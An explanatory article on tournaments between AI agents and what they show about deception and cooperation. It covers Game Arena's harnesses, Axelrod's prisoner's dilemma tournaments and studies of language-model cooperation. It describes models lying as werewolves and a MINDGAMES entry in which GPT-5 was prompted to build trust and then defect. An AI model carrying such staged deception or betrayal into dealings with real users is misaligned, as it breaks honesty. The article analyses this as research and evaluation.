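# Public Tournaments Between AI Agents as Evidence of Strategic Behavior

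## What a tournament between AI agents is and what it can show

A tournament between AI agents is a series of games that computer programs play against one another under fixed rules, with no human choosing the moves. Chess programs have met in such events since the 1970s. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now compete, often before a live audience, in poker, bargaining, and Werewolf, a game in which players accuse one another of secretly being werewolves. Some of these games reward a player for deceiving an opponent or breaking an agreement, which has drawn the attention of AI safety researchers. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, describes games as a controlled sandbox where a model can practice deception or detect it without real-world stakes.

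The main example is Game Arena, the platform Kelly writes about. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, opened it with chess in August 2025, then added poker and the party game Werewolf in February 2026.

Tournaments avoid some problems with the usual test of a language model, a fixed list of questions. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that strong models now come close to full marks, so the test no longer separates them, and that test questions leak into the text on which developers train later models. Letting people vote for the better of two answers gives fresh material, but the results then depend on the voters' taste, including a liking for long or flattering replies. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* notes that a game's difficulty rises with the opponent, so the test gets harder as the entrants improve.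 The rules settle who won, and because the organizers record every turn, anyone can replay a game and look for things the score does not capture. Those findings are less objective than the score, since somebody has to read the transcript and judge, for example, whether a player misled an ally.

### How a language model becomes a player

Every contest has entrants, rules, a scoring method and a schedule, and the better ones publish their logs. A chess program takes in a position and outputs a move, but a language model takes in and outputs text, so a contest between language models also needs a *harness*. This is software that describes the game to the model, gives it instructions and memory, and turns its text into legal moves. An *agent* is a program that chooses moves or messages in a game. For language models, the agent is the model together with its harness, and *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla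 and colleagues, 2026) uses the word the same way.

On each turn of a chess game in Game Arena, the harness gives the model the position in a standard notation, the moves so far and the model's color. It tells the model to play its strongest move, reason step by step and give the answer in a set form. The harness then finds the answer in the model's reply, which is often long, and checks it against the rules. If the move is legal, the harness plays it. If not, the harness tells the model that the move was illegal, without explaining why or listing alternatives, and the model may try again. After four failed attempts, the model loses the game. The penalty is milder in poker. After a second illegal action in a row, the harness checks for the model (stays in without betting) or, if there is a bet to answer, folds. In Werewolf, each reply has two fields, one for reasoning that the other players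 never see and one for the public message or vote.

These details affect the outcome more than one might expect. Lou and colleagues report that illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Game Arena chess competition. They then had the same model write its own move-checking code, which removed illegal moves from all 145 text games they tried. In the most extreme version, the model wrote a complete playing program in advance and took no part in the game itself. Google DeepMind's *Game Arena* repository includes other options, such as asking the model several times and playing its most frequent answer. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that adding modules for perception, memory and reasoning consistently improved a model's play.

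A harness can also misreport a model's moves. Kaggle's guide for developers, *Create an LLM Harness*, warns against code that searches a model's reasoning for a move when the model has given no usable answer. Such code tends to pick up an option that the model considered and rejected. In one game's archive, it had substituted moves 7,477 times, in 74% of the recorded games. A companion guide from Kaggle therefore recommends comparing the model's stated move with the one the harness submitted, turn by turn, which is possible only where logs exist. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that a score describes "the configured system, not just its base model". Two Werewolf contests with the same models can therefore test different players if the systems are configured differently.

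### Formats

In a *round robin*, every entrant plays every other entrant. A tournament with n entrants has n(n − 1)/2 pairings, so the ten models in Game Arena's poker contest formed 45 pairings and, at 20,000 hands each, played 900,000 hands. Organizers can also balance the conditions within a pairing. Each chess model plays white in half its games against each opponent, and poker opponents play each sequence of deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time.

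A *knockout* eliminates the loser of each match. Eight entrants need only seven matches to produce a winner, which suits a broadcast, and the chess exhibition that opened Game Arena took this form. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes matches of up to four games, with the first model to reach 2.5 points going through. But a knockout gives limited information about the entrants, because 21 of the 28 possible pairings never take place and a single unlucky match can remove a strong player. Google announced in advance that the official ranking would come from a separate round robin with over a hundred matches per pair, so a headline about the model that "won" may refer to either event. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues likewise keep brackets for "public communication" and base their analysis on round-robin data.

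In a *continuous ladder*, entrants can join at any time, their ratings change as they play, and there is no final. TextArena, a collection of text games, runs leaderboards of this kind with Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score between them. Entrants can abuse a ladder if they can pick their opponents. One bot leaderboard on Lichess, an online chess site, bans bots that "farm" weaker opponents or play too often against other bots with the same operator.

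### Who gains when

The scope for cooperation or deceit in a game depends on its payoffs, which game theorists set out in a table. One player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. Each cell lists the row player's points, then the column player's.

In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain equals the other side's loss. For example, two players, Row and Column, each show a coin. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they differ.

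| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a *cooperative game*, the players' interests coincide, and their only difficulty is coordinating. For example, two friends who have lost contact want to meet and do not care where.

| | Column: station | Column: museum |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: station** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: museum** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

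In a *mixed-motive game* the players share some interests and conflict over others. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row scores more by defecting whether Column cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for Column. But if both defect, each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. In the *iterated prisoner's dilemma* they play many rounds, and each can respond to the other's earlier choices, so cooperating can lead to a higher total score.

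Chess and two-player poker are zero-sum, so neither side gains by helping the other or has good reason to believe what the other says. Game Arena gives its chess and poker entrants no channel for messages. Games with more players are harder to classify. Werewolf sets two teams against each other, but the members of a team win or lose together. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for one map, so they cannot all gain at once, but any two can gain together at the expense of the rest. This makes the game mixed-motive for every pair considering an alliance.

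### Bluffs, lies and broken promises

Writers on these contests use "deception" for several kinds of conduct that need separate names.

A *bluff* is a move that makes the player's position look stronger than it is, under rules that everyone knows permit it. A *lie* is a statement that contradicts the agent's own information or recorded plan. An agent *breaks a promise* when it commits to a future move and then does something else, whatever it intended when it made the commitment. *Equivocation* is a statement that is true, or too vague to be false, but chosen to mislead the listener. *Collusion* is coordination between entrants who should be competing that harms other entrants or the contest.

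Poker is the simplest case for telling bluffing, lying and collusion apart. A player with worthless cards makes a large bet, and the opponent, fearing a strong hand, folds. This is a bluff, not a lie, because the player has asserted nothing and everyone at the table knows that large bets sometimes come from weak hands. If the contest allowed talk and the player claimed to have a pair of aces, that would be a lie. With a third player at the table, two of them could secretly agree never to raise each other, which would be collusion.

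Diplomacy is a board game about the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Players negotiate in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Their agreements are not binding. If England promises France to keep its fleet out of the English Channel and then orders the fleet in, it has broken a promise. It also lied if its recorded plan already contained the move when it sent the message, but not if it changed its mind after later news from Germany. If England had written only that a quiet Channel would suit both countries, while planning to invade, it would have been equivocating. England and France can ally against Germany without colluding, since the game invites alliances. They would be colluding if the two entrants had the same operator and had arranged before the tournament to help each other.

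In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. They remove one player each night, and by day the whole group debates and votes to exile a suspect. One of the other six, the Seer, can learn one player's role each night. A werewolf who announces "I am the Seer" is lying, because it has been assigned a different role. The rules allow such lies and everyone expects them, but they are not bluffs in the sense above, which covers moves and not assertions. A villager who sincerely accuses an innocent player has made a false statement without lying. The two werewolves who agree on a victim at night are cooperating as the game intends.

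The definitions also differ in the evidence they require. A researcher can establish a broken promise from messages and orders alone. To establish a lie, the researcher must know what the agent knew or planned. Assigned roles and private reasoning fields help with this, although a model's written reasoning may not be a complete record of what produced its move. Equivocation is the hardest to count because it depends on what the speaker expected the listener to infer.

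### Three claims, in rising order of difficulty

If a transcript shows an agent winning by lying, an observer might conclude that the agent can deceive, that it tends to deceive when it has a choice, or that it would deceive people outside the game.

Capability, meaning what an agent can do when the task demands it, takes the least evidence to show: clear instances, enough of them to rule out luck, and a known harness. Failure is less informative than success, since an agent may lose because of illegal moves or a faulty harness. A good capability test also makes the goal clear. Game Arena's designers wrote its poker instructions with advice from professionals, and the instructions tell the model to maximize its expected winnings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that a model might otherwise reasonably protect its chips or play to entertain. The Werewolf instructions put the team's victory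 above the player's own survival.

Instructions like these make the same games weaker evidence of *disposition*, what an agent tends to do when it has a choice. An agent assigned the role of werewolf and told to win can hardly play the part honestly, so its lies show little beyond the ability to lie. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between ability and tendency, and its 28 "propensities" include cooperativeness, competitiveness and Machiavellianism. It treats the first two as separate traits because a good team player may have plenty of both, but a contest that rewards only beating the opponent cannot distinguish them.

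A test of disposition must therefore offer a workable honest option alongside a dishonest one, in a prompt that favors neither. It must also be easy enough that skill does not decide the answer. An agent that keeps every promise in Diplomacy may be loyal, or it may have failed to notice when betrayal would help it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) addresses this confusion with deliberately easy questions. Each has three options, one for each extreme of a tendency and a third that a strongly biased agent would never pick. The paper criticizes many existing tests for asking a model what it would do in a situation without consequences. Games are better in this respect because a choice can at least gain or lose points.

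Win rates are a poor substitute for such a test. More skill generally helps a player, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak: in poker, someone who never bluffs is easy to read, and someone who always bluffs is easy to call. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues express this as

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is the strength of the agent's tendency, l and u are the limits of the range that the task rewards, and σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. The constant a sets how sharp the limits are, and A scales the peak to 1. The chance of success is highest midway between the limits and falls away on both sides, so two agents with equal scores may have opposite tendencies. Researchers have to count the choices themselves, and across varied situations. Luo and colleagues note that repeated answers to one task measure only the randomness in a model's output, while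 new games or tasks test broader variation.

A claim that a game shows how a model behaves elsewhere needs a successful prediction to support it. Luo and colleagues sort tests by what changes between measurement and prediction. A new map tests robustness under the same rules, a new mode tests adaptation to a variant, and a new game tests transfer to another title. All three remain inside games. To go further, researchers would have to measure the same model in a game and in ordinary work, such as negotiating a purchase for a customer, and show that the first result predicts the second. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues took a step of this kind with written tasks, using tendencies estimated on one benchmark to predict behavior on others. But they had used prompts to push the models toward those tendencies, so the result is weaker evidence about the models' default tendencies. Predicting from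 games is also difficult because players have accepted rules that permit deceit, while a customer has not. A model that lies as a werewolf may simply be following those rules.

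## Prisoner's dilemma tournaments and the evidence on cooperation

The iterated prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game in which researchers can watch programs choose between cooperating and exploiting one another. In the basic version the players cannot talk, so they cannot lie or break a promise. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, ran two tournaments of this game around 1980, and other researchers have since rerun, enlarged and disputed them. Language models now play the game with the same payoffs.

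### Axelrod's two tournaments

In 1979 Axelrod invited researchers from several disciplines to write programs for a round robin. All 14 entrants had already studied the prisoner's dilemma. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) sets out the rules. Payoffs followed the prisoner's dilemma table above, from 5 points for a lone defector to 0 for a lone cooperator. Every match lasted exactly 200 rounds, and the entrants knew this. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability on every move. The program with the most total points won. In a match, two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

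*Tit-for-tat*, the simplest program in the tournament, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Anatol Rapoport (not the Rapoport of the 2015 paper) wrote it. Tit-for-tat averaged 504 points a match, compared with 500 for the runner-up and 276 for RANDOM.

The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect. They scored 600 points or close to it against one another, so their order depended mostly on their scores against two of the less friendly entries, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Against Downing, one of the two, tit-for-tat scored 597 and the eighth-placed program scored 194. That match accounts for 27 points of the 32-point difference between their average scores.

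Tit-for-tat won again in Axelrod's second tournament, which had a larger field of 63 programs. Axelrod had sent entrants a detailed analysis of the first tournament and opened the second to the public, including readers of computer hobbyist magazines. He also concealed the length of the matches, because a player who knows which round is the last can defect in it without fear of retaliation. The announced rule gave each move a 0.00346 chance of ending the match, but Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that Axelrod actually drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair. Axelrod's report lists only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308 moves), but the average it gives implies that the fifth was 156.

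Axelrod put the double victory down to a program that was nice, quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy for an opponent to understand. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, list the advice he drew from it:

- Do not be envious of the opponent's score.
- Do not be the first to defect.
- Answer both cooperation and defection in kind.
- Do not be too clever.

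### How tit-for-tat wins without beating anyone

Arithmetic supports the warning against envy, even though the warning sounds odd for a competition. Suppose tit-for-tat plays five rounds against a program that always defects.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat's move | cooperate | defect | defect | defect | defect | |
| Opponent's move | defect | defect | defect | defect | defect | |
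| Tit-for-tat's points | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| Opponent's points | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **9** |

Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent. It either draws or loses by 5 points, however long the match. The players' scores differ only in rounds where one of them defects alone, and each such round gives the defector 5 points more than the other player. Tit-for-tat defects only in the round after its opponent does, so it defects as often as the opponent, or one time fewer if the opponent defects in the final round. In Axelrod's first tournament, it lost 600 to 595 against the runner-up and 230 to 225 against a program called Joss. The margins were the same, but the match against Joss hurt tit-for-tat far more because it scored so few points.

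A program that does well by cooperating needs others to cooperate with. If a second copy of tit-for-tat joins and all three programs play one another, the two copies cooperate throughout and take 15 points each from their match. Each finishes with 15 + 4 = 19 points. The defector finishes last with 9 + 9 = 18, even though it won both its matches. If the newcomer is instead a second defector, tit-for-tat finishes last with 4 + 4 = 8 points, while each defector gets 9 + 5 = 14.

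### How far the victory depended on the tournament

Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to work out which programs would have won under other rules. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners advancing to a final, and calculated the results for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat reached the final in 42% of cases, more often than any other program, but won only 11% of the tournaments. The original runner-up won 30%, and the program that had finished sixth won 25%. In a round robin of the eight nice programs alone, tit-for-tat tied for last place.

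The ranking criterion mattered even more. If programs had been ranked by matches won, as in most sports, tit-for-tat would have come last because it won none. The program with the most wins, twelve, finished in the bottom third on points. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, wins and points were negatively correlated (−0.45). That tournament allowed several programs per entrant, and a team from Southampton exploited this by submitting programs that helped one another.

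Their argument about payoffs has less support. They suggest that tit-for-tat might fail if a player who defected alone gained 200 points and the victim lost 200, while mutual cooperation earned only 1. They did not run that tournament, though they cite another researcher's simulations in which the winning strategy changed with the payoffs. Axelrod's claim for tit-for-tat in particular looks fragile, but their reanalysis does not overturn all his conclusions, since the eight nice programs still won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments.

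Chance and the choice of opponents also affected the results, as Knight and colleagues showed by rerunning the second tournament. The code of the first is lost, but the Fortran programs submitted to the second survive. The researchers got these running with minimal changes and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, with the same match lengths and fresh random numbers. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repeats, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in 1980, won most of the others. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of a cycle of retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether the opponent seems random or hostile. The program that originally came second had a bug, a counter that did not reset between matches, and the corrected version came twelfth.

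The reconstruction also shows that the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average. Entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or worked well with it. Knight and colleagues conclude that these conditions especially favored tit-for-tat. They then added one to four strategies at a time from a library of 209 others, in nearly 79 million combinations. Tit-for-tat still won most often, taking between 61% and 85% of the tournaments. When all 209 were added at once, however, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th, and tit-for-tat finished lower.

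*Noise*, a small chance that a move comes out reversed, exposes another weakness of tit-for-tat. Suppose two copies are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, just as the first goes back to cooperating, and from then on they take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round, alternating between 5 and 0, instead of 3, until another accident breaks the pattern. When the programs from Axelrod's second tournament played with 1% noise, cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Tit-for-tat fell from first place to below Borufsen's program, which finished tenth.

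Strategies that computers have trained to play the game do better still. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament of 200-round matches among 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times. The best strategy is a table with 64 rows. Each row gives the player's next move for one combination of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the player's own last two. An evolutionary algorithm filled in such tables over 500 generations. It started with 40 candidates, kept the ten that scored best, then varied and recombined them.

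Trained strategies took the first eleven places, and tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments. A program that always defects won about 162 of its 175 matches but missed the top 15 on points. When each move had a 5% chance of being reversed, trained strategies led again, along with one designed by a human. The trained strategies had an advantage because they had practiced against many of the opponents they later met. The result is therefore better evidence that a player can learn to exploit known opponents than that it would beat unfamiliar ones. Even so, the highest scorers never defected first. They cooperated with one another and took their extra points from weaker programs.

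Glynatsi and colleagues ran 45,600 tournaments among random groups of 3 to 195 strategies, with and without noise and with fixed or random endings. No strategy did well in all conditions. The Desired Belief Strategy, which models its opponent, typically came first under light noise but had placed only twelfth in the noiseless tournament of Harper and colleagues. Glynatsi and colleagues still recommend Axelrod's niceness for long or noise-free games, but they recommend quick retaliation in short matches and generosity in noisy ones. They also accept a little envy and some cleverness. Because they advise cooperating about as often as the other entrants do, a cooperation rate is hard to judge without knowing who the opponents were.

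### Language models as players

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports the first large series of tournaments to mix language models with the classic programs. Most of the seven tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic programs, an OpenAI model and a Google model. In each of five phases, the agents played a round robin, after which strategies that had scored above average could gain copies and those below average could lose them. The prompt for each move gave the model the payoffs, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after the current round. It instructed the model to maximize its total score, explain its reasoning and answer with one letter.

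The chance of ending determines whether cooperation pays. Take an opponent that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. If a match ends after each round with probability p, it lasts 1/p rounds on average. A player who always cooperates can expect 3/p points. One who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 4 + 1/p altogether. Cooperation is worth more when

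3/p > 4 + 1/p, that is, when p < 1/2.

At p = 10%, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. At p = 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns about 5.3. A player who follows the instruction to maximize points should therefore become less cooperative at some value of p between the two. The two newer models in the study reacted very differently.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash: share of cooperative moves | GPT-4o mini: share of cooperative moves |
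|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

In the last of these tournaments, the number of Gemini agents rose from two to 16. The other eight agents at the end played a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. GPT-4o mini and all the other strategies died out.

A final tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and removed the classic programs except RANDOM and a "Bayesian" one, which estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, all three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. After an opponent exploited them, Claude cooperated on the next move 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Gemini and the Bayesian program each grew from four agents to six, and Claude grew from four to five, while GPT-4o mini fell from four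 to three.

Payne and Alloui-Cros call these patterns "strategic fingerprints" and describe Gemini as ruthless and OpenAI's models as trusting. 404 Media reported the contrast under the headline *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*. The article ranked Gemini first in the final tournament and did not mention that a Bayesian program tied with it. Headlines about "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" also overstate the evidence, since the researchers tested small, cheap models and ran each tournament once.

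It is also unclear whether GPT-4o mini was trusting. It was told to maximize points, and cooperating was a poor way to do so when the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round. In one explanation, it cited the 75% figure and then chose to cooperate because this might build trust if the game continued. This explanation suggests a failure to work out the odds at least as much as a friendly disposition. Gemini's explanations mentioned the length of the game 94% of the time, compared with 76% for the OpenAI models. A model that correctly calculated the expected scores for cooperating and defecting, and still cooperated when defecting scored higher, would be much better evidence of a disposition to cooperate.

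A newer and broader study suggests that a company's models do not keep the same style for long. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt stated the number of rounds and used neutral letters for the moves, so that the word "cooperate" could not sway the model. In the prisoner's dilemma and related games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's small models fell from 50% (GPT-4o mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while Google's Flash models rose from 8% (Gemini 2.0) to 57% (Gemini 3). The 2025 description of Gemini as ruthless therefore did not fit its successor. Size also mattered, as OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

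In Affonso's study, defection less than doubles from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 Mini, rising from about 50% to 94%. These figures do not support Affonso's warning that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The 33-fold change is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 Nano.

The final round gave a cleaner comparison, because players knew it was the last and nobody could punish a defection afterward. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, while people usually cooperate 10 to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that it may not reason backward from the end of the game.

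The models also faced different opponents. Sixteen of them, mostly cheaper ones, played every other model in that group as well as fixed programs. The nine stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed programs, once per pairing. This affects the cooperation rates, since a player that reciprocates will cooperate more when its opponents do. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection, so its overall cooperation rate of 71.5% partly reflects the programs it played. Opponents' defections don't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since it cooperated only 2% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

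Two models appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88% of its moves in the 2025 tournament with a 10% chance of ending, and in 50% in 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% and 28.5%. GPT-4o mini was the more cooperative model both times, but both rates were at least 38 percentage points lower in the 2026 study, which used a different prompt, a known ending, other opponents and a wider set of games. A model's cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing these conditions.

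In another design, the model writes a strategy before the tournament but does not play the matches itself. Willis and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies in plain language, converted these into Python programs and had the programs play matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. They also simulated populations in which the more successful strategies spread. The follow-up study *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the result for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a persistent bias toward cooperation, with cooperative strategies taking over in most conditions. Because the researchers had requested each attitude, the result shows which kind of strategy the models wrote more successfully, but not which kind they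 would have chosen.

### When only the top score counts

In all these tournaments a player gained by collecting points, even if an opponent collected more. A three-player prisoner's dilemma at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, instead rewarded players only for finishing with the highest total. It was one of four games in a contest that the organizers describe in *MINDGAMES* (2026). A match had five rounds, each with a turn of open chat followed by a secret decision. Every player chose separately whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the other two, and each pair scored by the usual payoffs. At the end, the player or players with the highest total received +1 and the others −1.

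Suppose players A, B and C all cooperate throughout a five-round match. Each earns 3 points from each of the other two, or 6 points a round and 30 in the match. If A instead cooperates for four rounds, promises in the chat to continue, and then defects against both in the fifth, A earns 10 points in that round. B and C earn 3 each, from each other.

| | All cooperate throughout | A defects in round five |
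|---|---|---|
| A's points | 30 | 34 |
| B's points | 30 | 27 |
| C's points | 30 | 27 |
| Group total | 90 | 88 |
| Contest result (A, B, C) | +1, +1, +1 | +1, −1, −1 |

The group has lost 2 points, and two of its members have gone from sharing first place to losing. A would have received +1 without defecting if the others had also cooperated, but trusting them was risky. Defecting in the last round raises the defector's score, lowers the victim's and doesn't change the third player's. It can never make a player lose first place, and it may keep them there if someone else defects.

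An earlier defection shows the change in incentives more clearly. Suppose A defects against both opponents from round two onward, and from round three B and C defect against A while still cooperating with each other. A wins with 22 points to the others' 21, although cooperation would have brought it 30. Under Axelrod's scoring, giving up those 8 points would be a blunder. If A starts defecting in round one, the punishment lasts long enough that A loses by 18 to 19. Tit-for-tat loses by 5 points to any opponent that defects last, which is harmless in a tournament that adds up points but would be a disadvantage here.

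The results are consistent with this but do not prove it. The RLGaming team reported that the agents it trained for the small-model division drifted toward always defecting, and its entry won only 1.9% of 257 games. In the division without a size limit, the same team used GPT-5 with prompts that included instructions to build trust by cooperating early and then defect. Two of these entries won 69% and 86% of their games. Because the team told GPT-5 to use this strategy, the results are evidence that it can do so, but not that it tends to do so without instruction.

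The contest's treatment of errors makes its cooperation figures even harder to interpret. If an agent's decision was invalid, the game software replaced it with cooperation and continued the game. The organizers recorded no errors in 7,556 games of the prisoner's dilemma, compared with errors in half of the final-stage games of Secret Mafia, which had stricter rules. *MINDGAMES* acknowledges that the replacement rule partly explains the zero but still counts the game among those with the most interpretable rankings. That may be fair for judging who won, but not for judging who cooperated, because an agent that produced only invalid decisions would appear to cooperate perfectly and would give 5 points a round to any opponent that defected. The published logs keep each agent's original text, so a researcher could separate chosen cooperation from substituted cooperation.

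## Chess championships and how results become ratings

Chess is zero-sum, so players have no choice between cooperating and defecting as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. They exchange no messages, so they cannot lie or break a promise, and they cannot bluff because both see the whole board. A player can set a trap, but the opponent can see everything needed to detect it. Chess results therefore measure playing strength and provide almost no evidence about deception or cooperation. Chess matters here mainly because organizers of other AI contests borrowed its rating formulas.

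### Championships for chess programs

The first World Computer Chess Championship took place in Stockholm in 1974. Thirteen programs played four rounds, and the Soviet program Kaissa won. The body now called the International Computer Games Association (ICGA) ran the later championships, the last in 2024. Programmers could use any computer, so the results depended on the hardware as well as the program.

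Two online leagues later took over much of the championship's role. Chessdom, a chess news site, has run the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) since 2010. Chessdom's *Has Grok followed TCEC before Kaggle Game Arena AI chess matches?* says TCEC is often considered the unofficial world championship and broadcasts games around the clock. Chess.com started its own Computer Chess Championship in 2017. Both leagues run the engines (chess programs) on machines the organizers supply. They also play far more games than a week-long, in-person championship, with usually 100 in TCEC's final alone.

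The strongest engines make so few mistakes that they draw nearly every game from the normal starting position. To get decisive results, the leagues start games from positions a few moves in, chosen to give one side (usually White) a clear advantage. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colors, so that both get the better side once. An engine that wins with White and draws with Black wins the pair 1.5 to 0.5. If the advantage is too large, White wins both games and the pair is tied, so the best openings are close to the border between a win and a draw.

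The size of an engine's lead depends partly on the openings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one engine wins a single game in 100 from balanced positions and draws the rest, for a score of 50.5%. From unbalanced openings, the same engine might win 20 of 50 pairs of games by 1.5 to 0.5 and tie the others, for a score of 60%. The engines are the same in both tests, but the unbalanced openings make the gap between them easier to see.

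### The Rybka disqualification

Rybka, a program by Vasik Rajlich, won the world championship every year from 2007 to 2010. In 2011, after other programmers complained, the ICGA investigated and concluded that Rajlich had copied from the programs Crafty and Fruit without crediting their authors. The ICGA's rules required programmers to submit original work and fully disclose any borrowed code. It took away Rybka's titles and banned Rajlich for life.

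Rajlich denied the charge. The investigators did not have Rybka's source code, so they reverse-engineered the compiled program and compared it with Fruit's published code, especially the part that scores positions. Critics replied that two programs can share ideas without sharing code. In 2015 the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation, faulted the ICGA for imposing a lifetime ban, but it did not rule on whether Rybka had copied Fruit.

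If the ICGA was right, a person deceived the organizers about who had written Rybka. The program took no part in the deception, since it made no statements, had no information about its own authorship and played the moves it calculated to be best. The developers of a language model can likewise break a contest's rules without the model having any information about it. The records of Rybka's games could not have settled who wrote it, so the investigators examined the code.

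### The language-model exhibition of August 2025

Kaggle opened Game Arena with a three-day knockout chess tournament between eight language models. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) reports that preliminary test matches determined the seeding. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the models could not consult a chess engine or any other tool, did not get a list of legal moves and had up to 60 minutes for each move.

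| Round | Winner | Loser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterfinal | o3 (OpenAI) | Kimi k2 (Moonshot AI) | 4–0 |
| Quarterfinal | o4-mini (OpenAI) | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 4–0 |
| Quarterfinal | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Claude 4 Opus (Anthropic) | 4–0 |
| Quarterfinal | Grok 4 (xAI) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 4–0 |
| Semifinal | o3 | o4-mini | 4–0 |
| Semifinal | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3–2 |
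| Third place | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | 3.5–0.5 |
| Final | o3 | Grok 4 | 4–0 |

Illegal moves decided many of the early games. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025) reports that Kimi k2 lost all four of its games to o3, each within eight moves, by failing four times in a row to find a legal move. Kimi k2 played well while it could follow known openings, then got wrong where the pieces were or how they moved. Only one quarterfinal, Gemini 2.5 Pro against Claude 4 Opus, had more checkmates than forfeits. o3's 4–0 win therefore shows that Kimi k2 could not keep track of the board, but it is weak evidence of how well o3 plays. The match might have gone quite differently if the harness had listed the legal moves.

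Play became more coherent later. The Spectator's *llm chess* calls the standard woeful but notes that most games in the event ended in checkmate. Almost all of them began with the Sicilian Defense, presumably because people write about it so much. The engine leagues avoid this repetition by imposing a range of openings.

Grok 4 looked like the strongest entrant for two days. Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena* reports that it needed a tie-break to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then lost all four games of the final to o3, and the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* describes it losing its queen repeatedly. Four games are too few to tell whether Grok 4 was much weaker than o3 or played unusually badly that day, and the whole exhibition had only 33 games.

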